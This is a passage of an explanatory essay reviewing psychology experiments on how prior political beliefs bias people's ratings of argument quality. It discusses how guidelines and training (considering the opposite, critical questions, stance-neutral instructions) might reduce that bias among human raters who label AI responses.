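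If Edwards and Smith are right, their account would explain why considering the opposite could help more than trying to be fair. A supporter of the death penalty who imagines the reverse of a welcome result has a reason to look for faults in a study they would otherwise have accepted. If this is why it helps, considering the opposite should make people spend longer on arguments they agree with and find more faults in them. If it changed their ratings without doing either, there would have to be another explanation.

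### Asking people to set their feelings aside

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, appealed to fairness more persistently. In two studies with 126 and 136 students, participants rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action on a scale from 0 to 100. The arguments came from real sources, including political parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association, and the researchers edited them to be similarly complex. They repeatedly told participants to "set their feelings aside", to "rate the arguments fairly" and to be as "objective as possible". Participants also expected to have to explain the controversy to other students, which gave them another reason to be even-handed.

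A clear belief effect remained. Taber and Lodge added up each participant's ratings of the arguments in favour, subtracted their ratings of the arguments against, and converted the result to a score from 0 to 1. They then compared this score with the participant's earlier attitude, measured on the same scale. The slopes ranged from 0.33 to 0.47 across the two studies and two issues. A slope of 0.4 means that going from the most extreme opponent to the most extreme supporter raises the score by 40% of the scale.

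The third of participants who knew most about politics had slopes of 0.48 to 0.67, higher than those for the whole sample on both issues in both studies. Among the third who knew least, three of the four slopes were too small to be statistically significant, but the fourth was 0.69. These groups had only 17 to 24 people, so the individual figures are unreliable. But raters who know more can find more objections to an argument they dislike, and these figures give no reason to expect that hiring people who follow politics closely would produce more neutral labels.

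In the second study, participants also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They mostly attacked the ones they disagreed with. Quite a few simply wrote that they liked or disliked an argument, although the researchers had asked them to leave their feelings aside and concentrate on what made it weak or strong.

Taber and Lodge think that most people try to be fair but are largely unaware of how strongly their existing views affect them. That would explain why telling people to be fair achieves so little, since those who believe they are already fair have no reason to do anything differently. Taber and Lodge conclude that their participants "found it impossible to be fair-minded". But their study, like Edwards and Smith's experiments and the Argument Evaluation Test, had no group without the instruction, so it may still have helped a good deal.

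### Turning it into an instruction for raters

A guideline for AI raters could borrow the step from 1984 by asking them, before they choose, to imagine that each response had argued for the other side with equally good evidence, and to consider whether they would still make the same choice.

Considering the opposite is harder with arguments than with studies. A rater can easily imagine the study of neighbouring states finding the opposite result, because everything else about the study stays the same. A response that supports school vouchers because they let poor families leave a bad school can't be reversed this way. The rater would have to think up an equally good argument against vouchers, and people are worse at producing arguments for the other side. A supporter of vouchers who can think of only a weak argument against them might end up even more impressed by the original.

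The other method from 1984 used materials that make the opposite possibility more noticeable. It avoids this problem because raters don't have to invent anything. When two responses take opposite sides, the rater already sees a case for each. When both take the same side, a company could show a good response from the other side next to them. It could also ask raters to name the biggest weakness of each response before choosing, so that they look for faults even in the one they agree with. A company should test any version on its own raters before relying on it, because the 1984 experiments used different tasks. The extra step also takes time, so it would make sense to use it only for disputed questions, where raters' beliefs affect their judgements.

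### Whether it matters if raters only comply

People in experiments often guess what the researcher hopes to find and may try to provide it. Someone told to be unbiased can easily guess that the researcher wants similar ratings for both sides. They might comply by raising the score of an argument they dislike without thinking any better of it, so the ratings would not show that their judgement had changed.

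The 1984 comparison partly answers this objection. Lord and colleagues call the instruction to be fair the more "demand-laden" of the two, meaning that it puts more pressure on participants to give the answer the researcher wants. If participants had only been complying, that instruction should have worked better, but it worked less well. The materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also worked without telling anyone what to do. Still, participants told to consider the opposite could probably guess the purpose too, so compliance may explain part of the effect.

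A company that collects preference labels might reasonably say that none of this matters, since the reward model learns only from the labels. If a rater who opposes vouchers marks the better response as better, the label is correct even if they did so reluctantly and still think the response is nonsense.

Raters who only want to look fair will often choose the wrong label. In the death penalty experiment, the two studies were equally good on average, so a participant could look fair by giving them the same score and also be right. But in most pairs of AI responses, one is better. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of responses about vouchers, and in 80 of them the better response is on the rater's own side. A rater who tries to look fair by choosing each side 50 times will get at least 30 labels wrong. Raters who only want to look fair also have to notice that a text is political before they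 correct for bias. They may correct their ratings of an essay on abortion but not of a history answer with a subtle political slant.

Raters may also follow the instruction less closely over time. Participants in an experiment rate a few texts, often with a researcher nearby, whereas AI raters may label thousands on their own. A company could check for this by comparing the belief effect in raters' first week with the effect some months later.

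A company can also catch raters who only try to look fair by giving them pairs in which the response they agree with is clearly better. Such raters may do well when the responses are equally good, but they will make mistakes on these pairs.

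## Rating everyday political arguments on their evidence

Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, have run experiments that measure both discrimination and the belief effect, which the 1979 death penalty experiment couldn't do. They describe the first three in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025). Participants read eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", and rated how true they thought each one was. They then read one argument about each claim and rated its quality.

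In the first two experiments, the good arguments used statistics or a causal explanation. One used the statistic that the gun homicide rate in the United States is 25 times the average of 22 other rich countries. The bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that 49 people, mostly Democrats, first compared the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

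Participants in the experiments rated the good arguments higher, but their own agreement affected the ratings more. Deans-Browne and colleagues put the effect of belief in this first work at around 2.5 times the effect of quality, while Hedrih gives roughly three times for the first experiment.

Stating their beliefs first might have led participants to think that those beliefs should count when they rated the arguments. In the second experiment, half of them therefore rated the arguments first, and the order made no apparent difference. This result also makes it less likely that the arguments changed the beliefs participants then reported. If that had happened much, the belief effect should have been larger when the arguments came first.

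### Inconsistent arguments and appeals to authority

The bad arguments had such varied flaws that it was hard to know which flaws people noticed, so the third experiment used only two kinds of bad argument. An authority-based argument relies on a well-known person or organisation's support for its conclusion. In one example, the reason for keeping abortion legal was that Joe Biden, then president, had said that women's abortion rights must be protected. An inconsistent argument gives evidence for its conclusion, then evidence against it, then more evidence for it. In one example, the first claim was that abortions are safe procedures that protect lives, the second was that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable, and the third was that women have a right to bodily autonomy. The conclusion was that abortion should be legal, with no answer to the second claim.

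Deans-Browne and colleagues used the same kinds of argument in their 2024 study of 152 people in the United States. Its design is so similar to the third experiment's that the two may be the same study, so it is safest not to count them as separate evidence. Every argument was 75 words long. On the six-point quality scale, good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones scored 0.66 points higher than authority-based ones.

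Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed the rating by about 0.325 points in the direction of the participant's own view. The scale has six steps from "extremely false" to "extremely true", so the effect across the whole scale was 1.95 points. This effect was about the same for all three kinds of argument.

### Asking about the evidence

The 2024 paper describes the task only as rating an argument's quality from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". In a 2025 follow-up, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues told participants to rate quality "based on how well the evidence supported the argument's conclusion". This implies that raters' own opinions shouldn't matter but doesn't say so. Edwards and Smith had been much more explicit, telling participants not to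 judge whether the conclusion was true.

The follow-up tested 112 people in the United States. Each rated eight arguments, half good and half inconsistent, with equal numbers on the left and right. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.96). Each step up the belief scale added 0.20 points to the rating, or 1.2 points across the whole scale. The paper gives the step as 0.29 in one place, but this is almost certainly an error, because it would add up to 1.74 points rather than the reported 1.2 and it falls outside the step's confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.25.

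Whether people agreed with the conclusion made no noticeable difference to how much higher they rated good arguments than poor ones. There was no sign of an interaction between belief and quality, and the first work found none either. People who disagreed with a conclusion rated arguments for it lower overall, but they still gave good ones some credit.

The results can't show whether the criterion reduced the belief effect, because neither study had a group without its instruction. The effect fell from 1.95 points in 2024 to 1.2 in 2025, while the gap between good and inconsistent arguments hardly changed, but the two studies had different participants and partly different topics. In 2024, half of the arguments also opposed the claim that participants had rated, whereas in 2025 every argument ended with that exact claim. The 2024 participants may also have received a similar criterion that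 isn't in the paper.

### Does belief matter more than quality?

The original paper's title claims that belief plays a larger role than quality. That conclusion depends on which arguments the researchers chose, because they compared the whole range of belief with the gap between two particular kinds of argument.

| Study and arguments compared | Belief effect across the scale | Quality gap | Ratio |
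|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, good and authority-based | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| 2024, good and inconsistent | 1.95 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 2024, inconsistent and authority-based | 1.95 | 0.66 | 3.0 |
| 2025, good and inconsistent | 1.2 | 0.68 | 1.8 |

The ratio in the 2024 study could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.0 with the same participants and beliefs. Adding a fourth kind of argument, random sentences, might have widened the quality gap so much that quality came out ahead. Choosing only arguments of similar quality would have had the opposite effect. The original paper's summary is worded more cautiously than its title and gives beliefs "at least as large a role" as quality.

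Comparing people at opposite extremes of belief also makes the effect of belief look large. In the 2025 study, a difference of 3.4 steps of belief has the same effect as the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one. Two people who are each one step from neutral on opposite sides differ by only two steps, or 0.4 points, so quality matters more than belief between them.

Belief matters for a preference label when it changes which argument the rater chooses. Suppose a rater who is two steps above neutral on legal abortion and two steps below neutral on banning it compares an inconsistent argument for legal abortion with a good argument for a ban. Based on the average figures from 2025, the good argument gains 0.68 points for quality and the inconsistent one gains 0.8 points for belief, so the rater would narrowly prefer the worse argument. A rater only one step from neutral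 on each claim would prefer the better argument by 0.28 points. These predictions are rough because participants rated one argument at a time and may judge differently when they see two together.

### The same sentences with opposite conclusions

Arguments for and against legal abortion usually use different evidence, so supporters who rate their own side's arguments higher may find the facts in them more believable. The inconsistent arguments in the third experiment made it possible to check this, because the left-leaning and right-leaning versions for each topic contained nearly the same sentences in a different order, followed by opposite conclusions.

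Hedrih reports that left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version of an argument that matched their own politics. Since both versions contained almost the same facts, doubts about the facts can't explain the difference. Deans-Browne was surprised that people rated these arguments above appeals to authority, because the same evidence can't support both conclusions.

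The check is good evidence that people's beliefs affected their ratings. But some participants may have been answering sincerely, as with the argument about innocent people and the death penalty. Someone who cares more about bodily autonomy than about the danger of treating lives as disposable may think that all the evidence together favours legal abortion.

The belief effect also appears outside the United States. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on immigration with 840 adults in the United Kingdom. Both people favourable to immigrants and people opposed to them rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Deans-Browne worked on this study too, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

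### Judging only whether the reason supports the claim

A simpler task leaves less room for reasonable disagreement. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, gave university students one-sentence arguments about whether spanking is effective discipline for children and whether television violence causes real violence. The students had to "decide if the reason given supports the claim made" and mark each argument as acceptable or flawed.

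One flawed argument was that television violence causes real violence because children who watch violent shows often comment on them. The reason is plausible but doesn't support the claim. An acceptable argument was that spanking is ineffective because families who spank their children early on have to spank them just as often later. Even someone who believes in spanking should be able to see why that reason is relevant.

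Wolfe and Kurby used two measures from signal detection theory. In both, z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84:

d′ = z(proportion of sound arguments accepted) − z(proportion of unsound arguments accepted)

C = −½ × [z(proportion of sound arguments accepted) + z(proportion of unsound arguments accepted)]

d′ measures how well someone tells sound arguments from unsound ones, and C measures how reluctant they are to accept any argument at all. A student who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones has a d′ of 1.09 and a C of −0.29. Another who accepts 60% and 20% has the same d′ but a C of 0.29, which means the second student tells the arguments apart equally well but is stricter.

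In three experiments with 40, 118 and 173 students, belief affected how readily students accepted an argument (C) but had no significant effect on how well they told sound arguments from unsound ones (d′). Students were stricter with arguments whose claims they disbelieved, whether the reasons were relevant or not. The second experiment included students without strong views on the topics, and they were no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, so strong beliefs didn't seem to make people worse at recognising a relevant reason.

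Many students found even this task difficult. In the first experiment, their average d′ was 0.45 for arguments that television violence causes real violence and 0.82 for arguments that it doesn't. Someone who accepts about 60% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones would have a d′ of 0.5. People who are this unsure whether a reason is relevant may rely more on whether they agree with the claim.

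The third experiment also included 18 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Students with higher scores discriminated better but were not clearly less biased, which fits the earlier evidence on choosing raters by ability. Wolfe and Kurby note that the arguments they used were short and covered only two topics, so longer texts might give different results.

For longer arguments, it is less certain that belief leaves discrimination unchanged. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann found no interaction when they analysed the six-point ratings directly. But when they sorted the same ratings into two categories and used signal detection, discrimination improved as people believed a claim more strongly.

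The two methods can disagree because, as with the logic problems, a percentage point doesn't mean the same everywhere on the scale. Suppose people accept 95% of good arguments and 80% of bad ones when they believe the claim, and 70% and 50% when they don't. Believers then show a smaller gap (15 percentage points compared with 20) but a higher d′ (0.80 compared with 0.52). So the lack of an interaction in the average ratings doesn't prove that people distinguish good arguments from bad equally well whether or not they believe the claim.

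### A memory test

The belief effect may occur because people who agree with an argument recall other things they know in its favour, and then give the argument credit for evidence it doesn't contain. A supporter of gun control who reads an argument for it with one statistic about homicides might recall several others and rate the argument as if it had included them all.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested this idea with a surprise memory test after the ratings. For each argument, participants saw ten statements and rated how sure they were that each one had appeared in it, from 1 ("definitely new") to 6 ("definitely old"). If the explanation is right, people should be better at recognising real statements that suit their beliefs, but should also remember more statements that weren't there.

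Participants could tell old statements from new ones, since they rated the old ones 1.45 points higher on average. But across all the arguments, they weren't significantly more likely to think they had seen a statement if it suited their beliefs. Inconsistent arguments showed a small effect of 0.24 points between the least and most welcome statements, while good arguments showed none.

The belief effect on quality ratings was about as large for good arguments as for inconsistent ones, so a memory effect that appears only for inconsistent arguments can't account for both. The researchers suggest that people use their beliefs to fill in gaps when a task is difficult, and statements from inconsistent arguments were harder to recognise. But the test only included statements the researchers had chosen. Participants might have thought of other evidence while reading and later correctly remembered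 that it wasn't in the argument.

The result is also little evidence for or against Edwards and Smith's explanation that people search for faults in arguments they disagree with. Someone can think of several objections to an argument without misremembering it.

### When prior belief should affect a rating

Some researchers disagree that a belief effect is a failure to follow the instruction. They use Bayesian probability, which treats a belief as a probability and gives a rule for changing it in the light of evidence. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) develops a Bayesian theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content as well as its form. For example, the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't is poor, but the argument that a book is in the library because the catalogue doesn't list it as on loan is much better.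 Both treat the lack of contrary evidence as evidence, but the catalogue would probably show if the book were out.

*Rational argument, rational inference* explains that, under this approach, people's prior beliefs should influence how much a piece of evidence convinces them. In an experiment with 73 people, ratings of the arguments' acceptability varied with prior belief and the reliability of the source. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues accept that the effect of belief in their own study isn't necessarily irrational.

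A short calculation shows what this reply can justify. Suppose a supporter of vouchers thinks there is an 80% chance that vouchers improve schools, and an opponent thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a study whose result would be twice as likely if vouchers work as if they don't. If b is the reader's prior belief, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

new belief = b ÷ [b + x × (1 − b)]

Here x is how likely the evidence is if the conclusion is false, divided by how likely it is if the conclusion is true. Smaller values mean stronger evidence. In this case x is ½, so the supporter's new belief is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, and the opponent's is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%.

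| Question | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the conclusion now? | 89% | 33% |
| How much did your belief change? | 9 points | 13 points |
| How many times more likely is the evidence if the conclusion is true? | 2 | 2 |

Both readers have responded rationally. They should give different ratings if asked how convinced they are or how much the argument changed their minds, and the opponent's rating should be higher on the second question. But they agree completely about the strength of the evidence, so the basic Bayesian reply doesn't justify a belief effect when the question is how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

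### Can belief change the strength of the evidence?

Baccini and Hartmann go further and propose a model in which belief changes how strong the evidence seems. They replace x with a perceived value, x′:

x′ = 2x × (1 − b)^γ ÷ [b^γ + (1 − b)^γ]

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how belief distorts the evidence. When γ is ½, the supporter multiplies x by ⅔ and the opponent multiplies it by 4⁄3. The supporter therefore treats the voucher study as evidence of 3 to 1, and the opponent treats it as 1.5 to 1. Someone with a belief of exactly 50% sees it correctly as 2 to 1. The supporter's belief rises to 92% and the opponent's to 27%, so they are further apart than in the previous calculation.

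The model fits the lack of an interaction in Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments. Belief multiplies x by the same factor whether the argument is strong or weak. If people's ratings follow the logarithm of x′, multiplication becomes addition, and belief raises or lowers both ratings by the same amount. This is only weak support for the model, because a rater who gave a bonus to every argument on their own side would produce the same pattern.

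Baccini and Hartmann argue that the distortion can be rational because the argument prompts readers to consider a second piece of evidence, which is whether the conclusion fits their other beliefs. The supporter who reads the voucher study might also think about how competition has improved other services. If this makes it more likely that vouchers work, the supporter should weigh it along with the study.

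The supporter may already have used those beliefs to arrive at 80%, so counting them again would make the supporter too confident. Baccini and Hartmann acknowledge that the conclusion's fit with other beliefs also helps determine the prior, but they focus on how well it fits in light of the new argument. That would justify a further change if the study revealed a new connection, but it is harder to see why every argument about vouchers should reveal one.

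The order of arguments also matters in the model. Suppose a neutral reader sees two equally strong arguments, one for vouchers and one against. With γ at ½, the reader ends up at 55% if the argument in favour comes first and 46% if it comes second. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, the reader would return to 50% in either case. The difference arises because the reader counts their background beliefs again with each argument, and the first argument has already shifted those beliefs towards its side. A company that thinks its raters may behave like this should vary which response they read first.

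Even if Baccini and Hartmann are right about what people should believe, raters may need to answer different questions about an argument differently. As a rater, the supporter can reasonably draw on their knowledge of other services when asked which response left them more convinced. But that knowledge isn't in the voucher study, so they should leave it out when asked how well a response supports its conclusion. Otherwise the response gets credit for evidence that the rater supplied.

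Prior beliefs can still matter when readers decide whether to accept a reason. The good argument for legal abortion in these studies assumes that an unborn child has only the potential for life until it can survive outside the womb. Many opponents reject this, so they have grounds to think the argument provides little support. Asking them to assume the reasons are true would remove that source of disagreement, but experiments on reasoning suggest that people find this hard.

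Appeals to authority raise a similar problem, because their strength depends on how much the reader trusts the authority. Deans-Browne and colleagues cite Harris and colleagues, who found that people gave more weight to authorities they considered expert and trustworthy. Someone who thinks Biden understands abortion law well can reasonably treat his support as slightly better evidence than someone who thinks he doesn't. Deans-Browne and colleagues leave open whether people's political beliefs affect which authorities they trust. If they do, part of the belief effect for these arguments may reflect honest disagreement about the source.

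The Bayesian reply is much weaker against Wolfe and Kurby's findings. Their students only had to judge whether a reason supported a claim, and the reasons were acceptable in themselves. Already believing that television causes violence doesn't make a child's comments during a violent show better evidence that it does. Students who accepted such an argument more readily because they agreed with its conclusion were making a mistake, even if they were right about television.

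## Teaching raters what to check in an argument

Many of the students in Wolfe and Kurby's experiments had trouble distinguishing relevant reasons from irrelevant ones. An instruction to ignore their opinions would not have shown them what to look for. A guideline can show raters what to look for by listing critical questions, which are standard checks for a type of argument. For an argument that cites an expert, one such question is whether that person is an expert in the relevant field. Philosophers who study argument have written critical questions for many types of argument.

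Earlier experiments found that people largely judge arguments in line with critical questions even without training. But people may apply these questions mainly to arguments they disagree with. Teaching the questions could therefore help raters tell strong arguments from weak ones without reducing the belief effect, and could even enlarge it.

### A lesson in two questions

Researchers in Sweden tested such a lesson in a survey experiment with 1,217 people, published in the journal Argumentation in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read a short lesson before rating arguments. Another read the same lesson, then saw a written reminder and, next to each argument, a picture describing the argument types. The control group had no lesson and answered a question about where they lived.

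The lesson covered two types of argument. For an argument from authority, the critical question is whether the person cited is an expert in the relevant field. An argument from consequence recommends an action because it will have a desirable result, and the critical question is whether the action is likely to have that result.

Each participant then rated three strong and three weak arguments on a scale from 1 (the premises did not strengthen the conclusion at all) to 7 (they strengthened it a great deal). The researchers had written a strong and a weak argument on each of eight topics. In one strong argument, a leading expert in gerontology, the study of ageing, says that driving lessons for people over 70 would reduce accidents because they would update these drivers' knowledge of traffic rules and improve their driving. In the weak version, the expert is a cosmologist who studies the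 age of the universe, and the reason given is that the lessons would be an educational opportunity for the elderly.

Raters can use the question about expertise to tell the two versions apart, whatever they think of the policy. A gerontologist knows how ageing affects people, though perhaps not much about road safety, while a cosmologist knows no more about older drivers than anyone else. However, the weak version also gives a worse reason, so a participant could rate it lower without using the question they had learned.

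The question about consequences works less well on the trial's examples. In one strong argument, fibre reduces the risk of cancer because it stops the intestines from absorbing cancer-causing substances. In the weak version, the reason given is that fibre prevents tumours, which just repeats the claim. The expected result of eating the same diet is identical in both versions, so a participant who already has a view on whether fibre prevents cancer could give the same answer for both. To spot the difference, they have to notice that the weak version contains no explanation, and the lesson included no instruction to look for that.

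### Stricter ratings and slightly better discrimination

Participants used a scale from 1 to 7, but the average ratings lie between 0 and 1, so the researchers must have rescaled them. A change of 0.05 is therefore 0.3 points on the original scale.

| | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average without the lesson | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Change with one lesson | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
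| Change with lesson and reminders | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

All four falls in the ratings were statistically significant. One lesson lowered the average rating by about 0.04, and the lesson with reminders lowered it by about 0.06. This overall drop is the clearest effect in the trial. The wording of the lesson may partly explain it. Its readers were taught that the reasons in a good argument should be correct and support the conclusion, while the control group only had to judge support. Those readers may have marked arguments down because they doubted the premises.

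Discrimination improved significantly only with reminders, and the evidence for that gain is fairly weak. The gain was 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.02, so the true gain could be close to zero or as large as 0.08. The two lesson groups did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that reminders are necessary.

The gain is also small compared with how much ratings vary. After accounting for argument quality and for some people being stricter than others, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.30. If this variation is normally distributed, someone without the lesson would rate a randomly chosen strong argument above a weak one about 63% of the time, compared with about 66% for someone who had the lesson and reminders.

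Participants also compared the strong and weak versions of one argument side by side, which is closer to what AI raters do. On a scale where 0.5 means the two are equally strong and 1 means the strong version is much stronger, the control group averaged 0.70. Both lesson groups averaged about 0.03 higher, but neither difference was significant. Each person made only one comparison, so the trial could easily have missed a small gain.

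The control group was much worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones on political topics. The gap between strong and weak arguments was 0.23 for the four everyday topics, such as house paint and dogs in care homes, and 0.06 for the four political topics (two on tax policy, one on immigration and one on prison sentences). The difference may come from the materials rather than the participants' politics, because some of the political pairs differ only subtly. For example, the strong argument for taxing currency transactions is that the tax would make risky, short-term investments less profitable, and the weak one is that it would discourage unhealthy currency trading.

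Further analyses suggest that the lesson helped mainly with the arguments about immigration and prison sentences. With reminders, ratings of the weak arguments on these topics fell by 0.12 and ratings of the strong ones by 0.03. On everyday topics, both fell by 0.05, so raters got no better at telling them apart. The weak arguments about immigration and prison sentences cite an expert from a less relevant field, such as anthropology instead of criminology, the flaw the lesson taught people to find. But the pattern could be due to chance, because the researchers ran many such comparisons and the lesson was no more effective for arguments from authority in general than for arguments from consequence.

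### Why the trial doesn't measure the belief effect

All three groups, including the control group, read twice that they might think an argument is good even if they disagreed with its conclusion. The trial therefore tests what a lesson adds for people who have already received this stance-neutral instruction. It can't show whether the instruction itself changes ratings.

The researchers also checked whether the lesson worked differently for people with different politics and found no reliable difference. This doesn't show that the lesson works regardless of whether people agree with an argument, because the analysis didn't measure agreement. It placed participants on a left-right scale and analysed their ratings of the two tax arguments together, although one calls for lower taxes, which people on the right tend to favour, and the other for a tax on currency transactions, which people on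 the left tend to favour.

Suppose right-wing participants rate the first argument 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low, while left-wing participants do the reverse. Each group's errors cancel out, so both groups have the same average rating. A lesson that removed the bias completely would leave these averages unchanged, and the analysis would show no effect. The analysis of the other two political arguments, one for generous immigration and one for longer prison sentences, has the same problem. It places participants on a scale from green, alternative and libertarian views to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones, and people at either end would probably agree with one argument and disagree with the other.

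A reanalysis might be able to measure the belief effect, at least for one topic. Before the lesson, participants said whether they thought tougher prison sentences were a good proposal, and the argument about prison sentences concludes almost exactly that. The researchers could compare supporters' and opponents' ratings of this argument in each of the three groups. There should be about 900 of these ratings, enough to detect a large change in the belief effect but perhaps not a small one.

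### Putting on a thinking cap

Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*, measured the belief effect among supporters and opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law also known as Obamacare. Each participant read a news-style article about a real study of the law. One version reported that young adults' access to health care had improved, and the other reported no improvement. The articles were otherwise identical, and the two studies had used the same method and similar data.

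Participants rated the evidence on six seven-point scales, such as how convincing it was and how carefully the researchers had done the study. Drummond and Fischhoff averaged the six ratings. Everyone also took a test of 11 short scientific reasoning problems, some before reading the article and others afterwards. Taking it first was meant to bring people's reasoning skills to mind before they judged the evidence.

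In the third experiment, another group took the test first and also read that it would "warm up" their scientific thinking, which they should apply to the quality of the science and the strength of the evidence. Before rating, they were asked to judge "this one study". The instructions didn't mention their opinions.

The table shows how much higher people rated evidence that suited their view of the law than evidence that didn't.

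| | Control | Test first | Test first, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (605 people) | 0.18 | 0.31 | not tested |
| Experiment 2 (870 people) | 0.66 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Experiment 3 (824 people) | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The overall belief effect was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.5 in the other two. In the first, taking the test beforehand made people stricter with both kinds of evidence but didn't significantly change the belief effect. The second experiment also had a group take a numeracy test first, which didn't significantly reduce the belief effect either.

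In the third experiment, the test with instructions reduced the belief effect from 0.83 to 0.39 points, a drop of 0.44 points or about 0.38 standard deviations. People rated welcome evidence 0.28 points lower than the control group did and unwelcome evidence 0.16 points higher, so they weren't just being stricter.

Drummond and Fischhoff conclude that priming reduced the bias only when they also told people to apply their skills. The third experiment alone is weak evidence that these instructions were necessary. The belief effect was 0.49 with the test alone and 0.39 with the test and instructions. The standard error of this 0.10 difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.21, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The earlier experiments make the conclusion more plausible, because the test alone did not reduce the bias in either of them.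 But the control group in the third experiment was also more biased than those in the other two. If its belief effect had been 0.66, as in the second experiment, the reduction with the test and instructions would have been 0.27 and probably not significant.

No group received the instructions without the test, so the instructions might have worked just as well alone. If so, a company could add a sentence to its guidelines, which costs much less than giving every rater a reasoning test. But a general appeal to think harder may not be enough. In an experiment on common fallacies, people told to think analytically spent longer on the task but didn't change their minds more often.

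If Stanovich and his colleagues are right that able people gain most from being told to set their beliefs aside, the instructions in the third experiment should have helped good reasoners most. Drummond and Fischhoff found no significant difference, and their estimate was in the opposite direction. People with higher scores on the reasoning test also showed a larger belief effect overall. This is only a partial test, since the instructions didn't tell anyone to set their beliefs aside and the reasoning test doesn't measure general ability.

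### A specific question about the same article

In the second and third experiments, participants also had to choose the best of three criticisms of the study. The correct one was that the two age groups the study compared differed in more than whether the law affected them. In the second experiment, 73% of the control group chose it, compared with 81% of those who took the reasoning test first. In the third, the figures were 69% for the control group, 77% for those who took the test first, and 78% for those who also received instructions.

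People were about equally good at finding this flaw whether or not the study suited their views, but they rated the study clearly higher overall when it did. This is encouraging for critical questions, because it suggests that people can answer a specific question about an argument without much influence from their beliefs, even when those beliefs bias their overall rating.

But the multiple-choice question was easier than a rater's task because it listed the flaw as one of the options. Participants didn't have to search for faults, which is where Edwards and Smith think the bias arises. The question also didn't ask how serious the flaw was, so a supporter of the law could identify it correctly and still decide that it hardly mattered in a favourable study but invalidated an unfavourable one.

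### Whether the training lasts

The Swedish participants rated arguments in the same questionnaire that contained the lesson, whereas a company needs its raters to remember their training for weeks or months. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) describes a study of 459 Swedish upper secondary school students in which short lessons on disinformation had no long-term effect on their ability to tell credible from misleading news. Judging news is a different skill from judging arguments, but the result gives reason to doubt that one lesson would be enough.

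*Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news* has a design that would suit a trial of rater training. The researchers compared a lesson on informal fallacies, which are common kinds of faulty argument, with a more general lesson on fake news and online persuasion. They tested participants seven to ten days later to rule out short-lived effects. The general lesson is a better control than a question about where people live, because any difference between the groups is less likely to come from having just read something about persuasion.

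### Writing the questions into a guideline

A company could have raters answer critical questions about each response before choosing one, but it would have to word the questions carefully. Suppose a response argues for vouchers on the grounds that schools will compete for pupils and test scores will rise as a result. The question from the Swedish lesson would be whether vouchers are likely to raise test scores. Supporters and opponents of vouchers disagree about that, so the question would encourage raters to judge the response by their own opinion.

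It is better to ask raters whether the response gives a reason to expect higher scores or merely repeats that they will rise. Raters on both sides should be able to agree that competition is a reason, even if opponents think it is a poor one. This question also helps them spot the flaw in the weak argument about fibre, but it covers only the reasoning. If accuracy matters too, raters need a separate question about whether the facts are correct, and preferably time to look them up.

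Raters should have to answer the same questions about both responses. If they only keep a list of questions in mind, as in the Swedish trial, they can check the side they dislike more thoroughly than the other. *Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (2018) describes a university course that combined critical questions with diagrams on which students wrote arguments on one side and counterarguments on the other. A similar exercise, which resembles considering the opposite, could be useful in training but would take too long for every pair of responses.

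Questions for raters can be open or closed. One proposal in the philosophy of argument is to ask open-ended questions about individual premises, so that readers can judge how strong the reasoning is and not just whether it passes. Yes/no questions, which some crowdsourcing projects use, are quicker to answer and make it easier to compare raters. A company could use them to find out at what stage the belief effect occurs. If supporters and opponents of vouchers disagree about whether a response explains its claims, opinion is affecting how they answer the question. If they give the same answers but still prefer different responses, the bias is probably in how they weigh the answers.

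Training also has to teach raters which question to use. Münchow, Tiffin-Richards and colleagues (2023) note in *Promoting students’ argument comprehension and evaluation skills* that university students often lack the skills to understand how an informal argument fits together and to judge whether it is plausible. They developed a separate training programme for each skill. Raters need both, because someone who doesn't notice that a response relies on an expert won't ask about the expert's field. The Swedish participants learned about only two types of argument and then read three-sentence examples, while an AI response may combine several types in one paragraph. A company could limit the list to a few flaws common in its own chatbot's answers.

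If a company collects scores instead of choices, it shouldn't mix scores from before and after such training. The Swedish results suggest that trained raters would be stricter with good and bad responses alike, so a response could score lower just because someone rated it after the training.

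## "Disregarding your own opinion" in argument-quality datasets

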